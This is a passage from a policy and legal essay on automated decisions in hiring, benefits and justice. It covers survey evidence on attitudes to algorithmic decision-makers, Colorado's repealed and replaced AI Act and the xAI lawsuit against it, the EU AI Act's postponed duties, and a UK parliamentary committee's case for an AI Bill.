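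Many participants were also willing to give up some accuracy for speed. On average, British participants accepted about five percentage points more wrongful refusals for each week saved, and Americans accepted 2.4 points more. People who received benefits were more reluctant to use AI than those who didn't, by nearly six points on the scale in both countries. Those who didn't receive benefits overestimated how willing claimants were to use AI, even when Dong and colleagues paid them to guess correctly. Telling people that claimants could ask for redress made little difference to these preferences.

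Bansak and Paulson's *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers* comes closer to the case of a machine that decides better. About 9,000 Americans chose between pairs of decision-makers, each human or algorithmic, for bail or bank loans. They saw figures for each one's errors, including how often it wrongly turned down white and minority defendants or applicants. With these figures held equal, people on average still preferred humans.

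That average includes two sizeable groups of roughly equal size. One believed that humans perform better in the real world and preferred them, while the other believed the opposite and preferred algorithms, though slightly less strongly. Participants may not have fully believed the figures they were shown, so part of the apparent preference for humans could be a belief that humans make fewer mistakes. On average, then, people still prefer humans when told that the machine is equally good, but nobody has clearly shown that they would if they were convinced that the machine was better.

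In the experiment in *Ruled by robots* (2024), more than 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a person for deciding how to redistribute money. Yet they rated the decisions made by humans more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on how much they gained and on their own ideas of fairness, which suggests that asking people who should decide measures something different from asking them to rate a particular decision.

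Better procedures reduce the preference for humans. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany official letters about a refugee's request to move, a nursery place and a university application. An official had signed some of the letters, while others stated that the decision was fully automated. For the nursery place, the human's advantage in fairness on a seven-point scale depended on the reasons in the letter:

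| What the refusal said | Human advantage (points) |
|---|---|
| No reasons | 0.63 |
| The office had followed the applicable regulations | 0.81 |
| The general criteria for allocating places | 0.51 |
| The criteria, and that applying to nurseries further away could have succeeded | 0.36 |
| The criteria, and that the chosen nurseries were full | 0.26 |

For university admission, specific reasons almost eliminated the gap. Across all three settings, the results imply that people rated an automated refusal with a specific reason about 0.6 points fairer than a human refusal with none. A claimant refused without explanation might therefore gain more from being given a reason than from having a human make the decision.

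### What surveys can establish about a right

*Fair governance with humans and machines* gives two reasons why public opinion is relevant to how governments should make decisions. The first is that democratic governments should respond to citizens' views about procedure. The second is that people who consider a procedure fair are more likely to accept its results and obey the law. A government could reasonably keep human judges for these reasons even if no defendant had a right to one.

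But a right is supposed to protect people whatever the majority prefers. A defendant's claim to a human judge would be no weaker if 60% of the public wanted algorithms to sentence offenders. Even if 90% wanted humans to calculate benefits, that would not show that software wronged anyone. The British and American results illustrate the danger of relying on majority opinion, since most people don't receive benefits and misjudge what claimants want.

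People can also be satisfied by too little human involvement. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) had 7,651 participants assess sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Human review eliminated the overall gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the reviewer barely looked at the case. Among Black liberals it closed the gap only partly. If people were owed only perceived fairness, a cursory review by a judge would usually be enough, although it would give the defendant neither a real hearing nor a judge who had chosen the sentence.

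Surveys are better at testing the factual claims within a moral argument. The claims that people find a hearing before a machine worthless, or that nobody could accept an automated refusal as fair, are predictions, and these experiments are evidence against them. The experiments cannot test whether a defendant facing fifteen years in prison deserves a judge who understands what fifteen years in prison means. The participants were also reading about someone else, John Smith, being refused bail, so their answers may not show how they would judge a refusal of their own.

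## Whether AI-specific rules add to general law or weaken it

A rejected applicant may need an AI law to have a person reconsider her case, and she will need equality law if she suspects sex discrimination. She is better off with both than with either alone, unless the AI law takes away something equality law would have given her.

An AI-specific law adds protection if it applies earlier than general law, for example by making an employer test its software before the first applicant uses it. It also adds protection if it binds the software company or reveals harm that people could not otherwise see. It weakens protection if it replaces a general duty, narrows the conditions that trigger one, or lets a company answer a discrimination claim by showing that it followed the AI law. The same statute can do both. A statute that is not yet enforceable adds little protection, but it may already stop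 other legislators from acting.

American medical law shows how a specific law can replace a general one. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient's balloon catheter burst during heart treatment, and he sued the manufacturer under the ordinary law on negligence and defective products. The US Supreme Court rejected the claims because a federal regulator had approved the device in advance and Congress had barred states from adding different requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost an arm after an injection sue the drug's maker, although the same regulator had approved the drug's label. The drug statute had no clause like the one on devices. Advance approval therefore doesn't have to remove people's rights under general law, but it can if legislators draft one clause badly.

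### Colorado's duty of care and the lawsuit against it

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, was the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, explains that the Act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. The Act also required impact assessments and risk-management programmes.

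Colorado's duty of reasonable care would have added a lot to general law, because disparate-impact claims usually come only after a practice has harmed a group. The duty concerned a company's conduct, so the attorney general could have enforced it against a software company that had never looked for bias, before any applicant had sued. The Act presumed that a company following its requirements had taken reasonable care, but only in cases brought by the attorney general, so an employer could not have used the presumption against someone suing under equality law.

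The Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis criticised its "complex compliance regime" even while signing it, according to the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, and businesses pressed for changes. On 9 April 2026, less than three months before the Act was due to start, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *xAI v. Weiser*, lists six constitutional claims, including free speech and equal protection. xAI argued that the Act would force developers to give up objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice.

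The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Its equal-protection argument is roughly that the outputs of AI systems will inevitably differ between groups, and Colorado's law makes companies look for these disparities and correct them under threat of liability, although no court has found any discrimination. The department argues that the safest correction is to adjust the system until its outputs no longer differ between groups, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". In its view, the state is then pressing companies to treat people according to race and sex, which the Constitution forbids it to do.

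The argument is weakest where it infers that correcting a disparity requires calibrating by group. An employer whose software shortlists too few women for payroll jobs could drop an irrelevant forklift-licence requirement and still treat every applicant alike. But the pressure the Justice Department describes is real where no such correction is available. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

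The Justice Department (2026) also objected to an exemption in the Act for systems that companies use to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination". This objection is narrower, and Colorado could have met it by deleting the exemption.

The Justice Department's main argument would also apply outside AI, since employers who test a written exam for disparate impact face the same temptation to adjust the results. Justice Scalia wrote in *Ricci* that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate-impact law is compatible with equal protection. If courts accepted the Department's argument in full, it could therefore undermine the general law that applicants would rely on without an AI law. No court has ruled on the argument in this case.

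### What Colorado kept

On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk lists the duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and mandatory risk-management programmes among the parts legislators left out.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
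| Impact assessments | Required | Not required |
| Information from developer to deployer | Required | Required |
| Notice to the person affected | Required | Required before use, with more detail within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Discrimination claims by individuals | Existing law | Existing law, with new rules on how developers and deployers share liability |

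The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* keeps human review and gives it a strict new definition. The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision, be trained, and consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, which for a job application would normally include the CV. The reviewer must also know the main factors behind the output and must not "default to the system output". A recruiter who clicks "confirm" on every rejection fails several of these conditions.

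The right to this review is weaker than the definition suggests. Under the 2024 Act, an employer could refuse human review on appeal if it was not technically feasible, which is hard to argue when the task is reading a CV. An employer can more easily argue that review is not commercially reasonable. If software rejects 400 people a day, one in ten asks for a review and each review takes 15 minutes, the employer needs ten hours of trained staff time a day. A large retailer could afford that but might still say the cost was out of proportion to the few decisions that would change.

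In Colorado, a rejected applicant will at least learn that software influenced the decision. She can ask for the software's name and developer and for the types and sources of personal data it used. She can have factual errors corrected, but she cannot demand a correction of her score. The disclosures required by law also won't show her that the software shortlisted 60% of the men and 42% of the women. The impact assessments that Colorado abandoned were more likely to uncover a gap like that.

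The new law also excludes some tools. It does not cover a spreadsheet that uses no machine learning and requires a person to analyse the results, or a tool used solely to summarise information for administrative review. Equality law still covers both. An employer's spreadsheet that deducted points for career breaks could harm women just as an AI system could, and a summary could leave out an applicant's best experience.

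Going by Davis Wright Tremaine's description, SB 26-189 does not make compliance a defence to discrimination, but it requires courts hearing state discrimination claims to divide liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault when such a system influenced the decision. A software company can therefore owe part of the damages, which Mobley has spent years trying to establish against Workday under federal law. The two companies cannot use a contract to shift liability for discrimination from one to the other.

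Dividing liability could also leave an applicant with less. Suppose she wins $50,000 and the court finds the employer 60% at fault. If each company owes only its own share, the employer pays $30,000, and she has to recover the other $20,000 from a software company that may be insolvent or hard to sue. Developers are generally not liable when a deployer uses a system outside its intended or documented purpose. A developer could therefore protect itself by describing its scores in the documentation as only "an aid to reading CVs". The EU's AI Act deals with this better because it requires providers to plan for foreseeable misuse.

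Connecticut's ban on using AI as a defence to discrimination claims is a simpler way to connect AI-specific rules with general law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that the state's new AI statute added the ban to existing anti-discrimination law. Most of the statute's disclosure duties for hiring tools start only in October 2027, but the ban already applies. It places no extra burden on careful employers and removes a defence that others might have tried.

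### A law that nobody may be able to enforce

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce SB 26-189, and people cannot sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected. The attorney general has also agreed not to enforce the law for now.

On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge barred the attorney general from starting investigations or enforcement under the 2024 Act or any replacement that legislators passed in the same session. The order covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to file that request. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket listed no such request by 16 November.

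If Colorado adopted its rules on 18 December, xAI could wait until 15 January to file, and the court might take months to decide. An employer that ignored the law during that time could escape penalties for doing so. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* treats the order as a promise not to enforce the Act against xAI, while Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports a pause for everyone. The order's wording fits the broader reading, since it does not limit the bar on enforcement to xAI.

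It is also unclear how much of the lawsuit remains. The new law does not require companies to look for group disparities, so most of what the equal-protection claim challenged is gone. xAI may amend its complaint and could still argue that compulsory notices and documentation violate free speech.

Colorado's rules could strengthen or weaken human review. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for adopting them. The first draft, released in August, set detailed standards for meaningful review and for when a system "materially influences" a decision. The attorney general's office revised it in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that parts of the revision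 went beyond the statute, including a presumption that some outputs materially influence a decision. The Chamber also wanted at least a year to comply. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw points out that this offer does not bind it later. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the law to take effect on 1 January.

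The Justice Department's intervention in Colorado is part of a wider federal campaign against state AI laws. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg links it to an executive order of December 2025, which set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and to a legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026. Attempts to override state AI laws through Congress had failed by the time the department joined the case. In July the administration made a further proposal against these laws. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

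These attacks expose a practical weakness of AI-specific law: opponents can identify it by its subject and ask Congress or a court to remove it. A state's general anti-discrimination statute is harder to remove, because doing so would also affect employers who use no software. But a state that relies only on general law gives up early testing, and the same administration has withdrawn federal support for disparate-impact claims. An applicant in Colorado could find that nobody enforces the human review requirement and that she has to pay for a discrimination claim herself.

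### The EU's postponed duties

The EU has kept the kind of duties that Colorado abandoned, but most of them do not apply yet. The amending regulation of July 2026 did not change Article 14 of the AI Act, but it postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Over those 16 months, an employer whose software rejects 400 applicants every working day would reject more than 130,000 people.

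The European Commission proposed a delay mainly because technical standards and other support for companies were not ready. This is a fair reason to delay Article 14, because "effective" oversight is hard to design without a standard, and the European standard on it is still a draft. The reason is weaker for simpler duties, such as telling applicants that software helped to decide their case.

The delay may also have a permanent effect. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Hiring software first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 while its design stays much the same. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply regardless. Few software companies leave a product unchanged for long, but they and the regulators may disagree about which updates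 are significant.

The AI Act does not replace general law. The GDPR and the equality directives still apply, including the directives' rules on the burden of proof. According to the Act's recitals, classifying a system as high-risk does not mean that its use is lawful under other legislation. An employer that met every requirement of Article 14 would still have to justify a shortlist of 60 men and 42 women. Following a harmonised standard would create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but not with equality law.

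A judge might still be swayed by the certificate when deciding whether the employer's method was proportionate. The employer will say it bought compliant software and trained its overseers as the provider advised. That evidence should count for little if nobody tested the software on the employer's own applicants.

Complying with one law can also change whether another applies. If an employer responds to Article 14 of the AI Act by having recruiters genuinely consider each CV, applicants lose the protection of Article 22 of the GDPR, though they may be better off because a person has considered their case.

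The Act is most likely to weaken protection by restricting national legislators. Its aim is to create a single market for AI, so member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises it (recital 1). A country that disliked the delay probably could not impose its own version of Article 14 on software companies in the meantime. It could still pass rules that favour workers, which the Act permits, or strengthen its general equality law.

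The EU itself has done the latter. Two directives of 2024 set minimum standards for equality bodies, the public institutions that help victims of discrimination, and member states had until 19 June 2026 to comply. The bodies must have adequate resources and the power to conduct inquiries into suspected discrimination. These powers apply whether or not an employer uses AI, and their introduction did not depend on a technical standard.

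The AI Act will make these inquiries more useful once its duties begin. Article 77 gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, access to the documentation that companies must keep under the Act. An equality body could then ask for the provider's accuracy figures for women, which an applicant would struggle to get herself. In this way, the Act helps people use general law. But until December 2027, most providers of hiring software have no duty under the Act to produce these documents.

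### Using sensitive data to find discrimination

To find out whether software disadvantages an ethnic group, someone needs to know which applicants belong to it. The GDPR prohibits organisations from processing data on ethnic origin, health, religion and certain other matters unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on this list, so an employer can check for a gap between men and women more easily than for one between white and Black applicants.

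There are good reasons for both laws. An employer that holds a list of its applicants' ethnic origins could misuse it or lose it to hackers. But deleting data to protect privacy can destroy evidence of discrimination. In *Bridges*, for example, the police had deleted the facial data that could have been used to check whether their software was biased.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 was a compromise. It allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data exceptionally, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They first had to establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They also had to restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended.

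These conditions protect applicants but make testing harder. The provider trains the software, while the employer receives the applications and might ask applicants about their ethnic origin. Bias may appear only when the two combine their information, for example because one employer's applicants differ from the people in the training data. In proposing the 2026 amendment, the Commission sought to extend the permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. This would let employers test the software on their own applicants without sending sensitive data to the provider.

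The amount of data needed to detect a gap in selection rates depends on the size of the gap. An employer can detect a difference between rates of 60% and 42% with a hundred people in each group. It would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of five percentage points around a selection rate of 50%. A small employer could not collect data on that many people, while a provider with three hundred customers could do so only by gathering sensitive data from all of them, which privacy law tries to prevent.

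Asking for ethnic origin on a separate form that recruiters never see reduces the conflict but doesn't resolve it. Some applicants will refuse to answer, and those who fear discrimination may be the most likely to refuse. A low response rate could hide the discrimination the employer was testing for. Legislators have to decide how much intrusion to accept for a better test.

### The EU's promise under the AI treaty

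The postponement also affects an international commitment. When the EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI treaty on 15 May 2026, it had to state how it would deal with private companies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the EU declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies that market or use AI "through the implementation of" the AI Act, and that other EU law "may also apply".

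Less than two months later, legislators postponed the parts of the Act most relevant to that promise. The EU is not in breach, because the treaty is not yet in force. It takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it could precede the Act's high-risk duties only if enough other signatories ratified it by the end of August 2027. The EU would then have to rely on other EU law and the parts of the Act that already applied, such as its bans on certain practices, to comply.

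The two instruments will not fully match even after December 2027. The treaty covers AI systems that may interfere with human rights, while the Act reserves its strictest duties for listed uses, so a company could harm someone's rights with a system that is not on the list. The treaty also requires effective ways to challenge decisions. The Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, but the authority's job is to make companies comply, and it need not reverse the disputed decision.

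The other EU law mentioned at the end of the declaration is therefore more important than its position suggests. Equality law gives the applicant a claim that can lead to compensation, and the GDPR may give her a human review. Norway avoids the problem by promising in its declaration to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, without tying them to a particular statute. Norway will still need laws to carry out that promise, but a delay to one of them would not change the promise.

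### A British committee's case for an AI Bill

The UK has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and it has no AI Act. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, called for one. Its report followed an inquiry that lasted more than a year, with ten hearings and over 70 written submissions.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, though these organisations are often less able to find or prevent harm. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) adds that existing law applies mainly when someone uses a system, and that regulators cannot test systems before release or block those they consider too dangerous. The AI Security Institute, a government body, examines models only if their developers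 agree, and it has no statutory powers.

The committee lists the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections, along with a lack of transparency and the lack of an effective remedy. It wants stronger and clearer data protection rules on automated decisions because it does not accept that a person's mere presence counts as meaningful involvement. This change would not need an AI Bill, since ministers can already define meaningful involvement by regulation. They could, for example, specify that a recruiter who merely approves automated scores is not meaningfully involved.

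Its other proposals would need new legislation. According to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*, the Bill would classify systems by risk, impose due diligence duties on everyone in the supply chain, and require advance approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Organisations would have to disclose when they use AI that significantly affects people. The committee sees the EU's AI Act as a possible "useful point of departure" for the due diligence duties. The committee's proposals would go beyond the Act by banning the development of very powerful AI systems that risk serious and widespread harm, including by escaping human control.

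Such a Bill could fill gaps in the protection of job applicants. Software companies would have duties before an employer bought their product, and applicants would learn that a system had scored them. A single AI regulator, which the committee also proposes, would give applicants one place to complain instead of at least 13. But the regulator could draw money and expertise away from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would still have to support discrimination claims that do not involve AI.

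*Riegel* illustrates the risk of advance approval. After *Bridges*, a British police force may not rely on a manufacturer's assurance alone that its facial recognition is unbiased, but it may rely on independent verification. If a new regulator approved the software, the police could present that approval as the verification. This would be reasonable if the regulator had tested the software on similar cameras, crowds and watchlists. But if the regulator had tested it only on clear photographs in a laboratory, the approval could replace a useful investigation with a weaker one. Parliament could prevent this by providing that approval is not a defence under the Equality Act and does not discharge a public authority's equality duty.

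Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* recommends treating AI like any other technology and expecting it to comply with human rights law, but it also criticises the government for failing to adopt a binding instrument on AI. These positions are compatible if an AI-specific law supplies what general law lacks, such as access to evidence, without changing the legal standard for discrimination.

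The government had two months to reply to the committee. The deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International, which joined others in writing to the Prime Minister to protest. The committee had been hopeful because the new Prime Minister let the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attend Cabinet. But Narayan had defended regulation by sector in evidence to the same committee, so his promotion was a weak sign that policy would change.

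In the July 2024 King's Speech, which set out its plans for Parliament, the UK government promised AI legislation, but only for companies developing "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Software that scores CVs can be simple and still reject thousands of people, so the government could keep its promise without giving rejected applicants any new rights.
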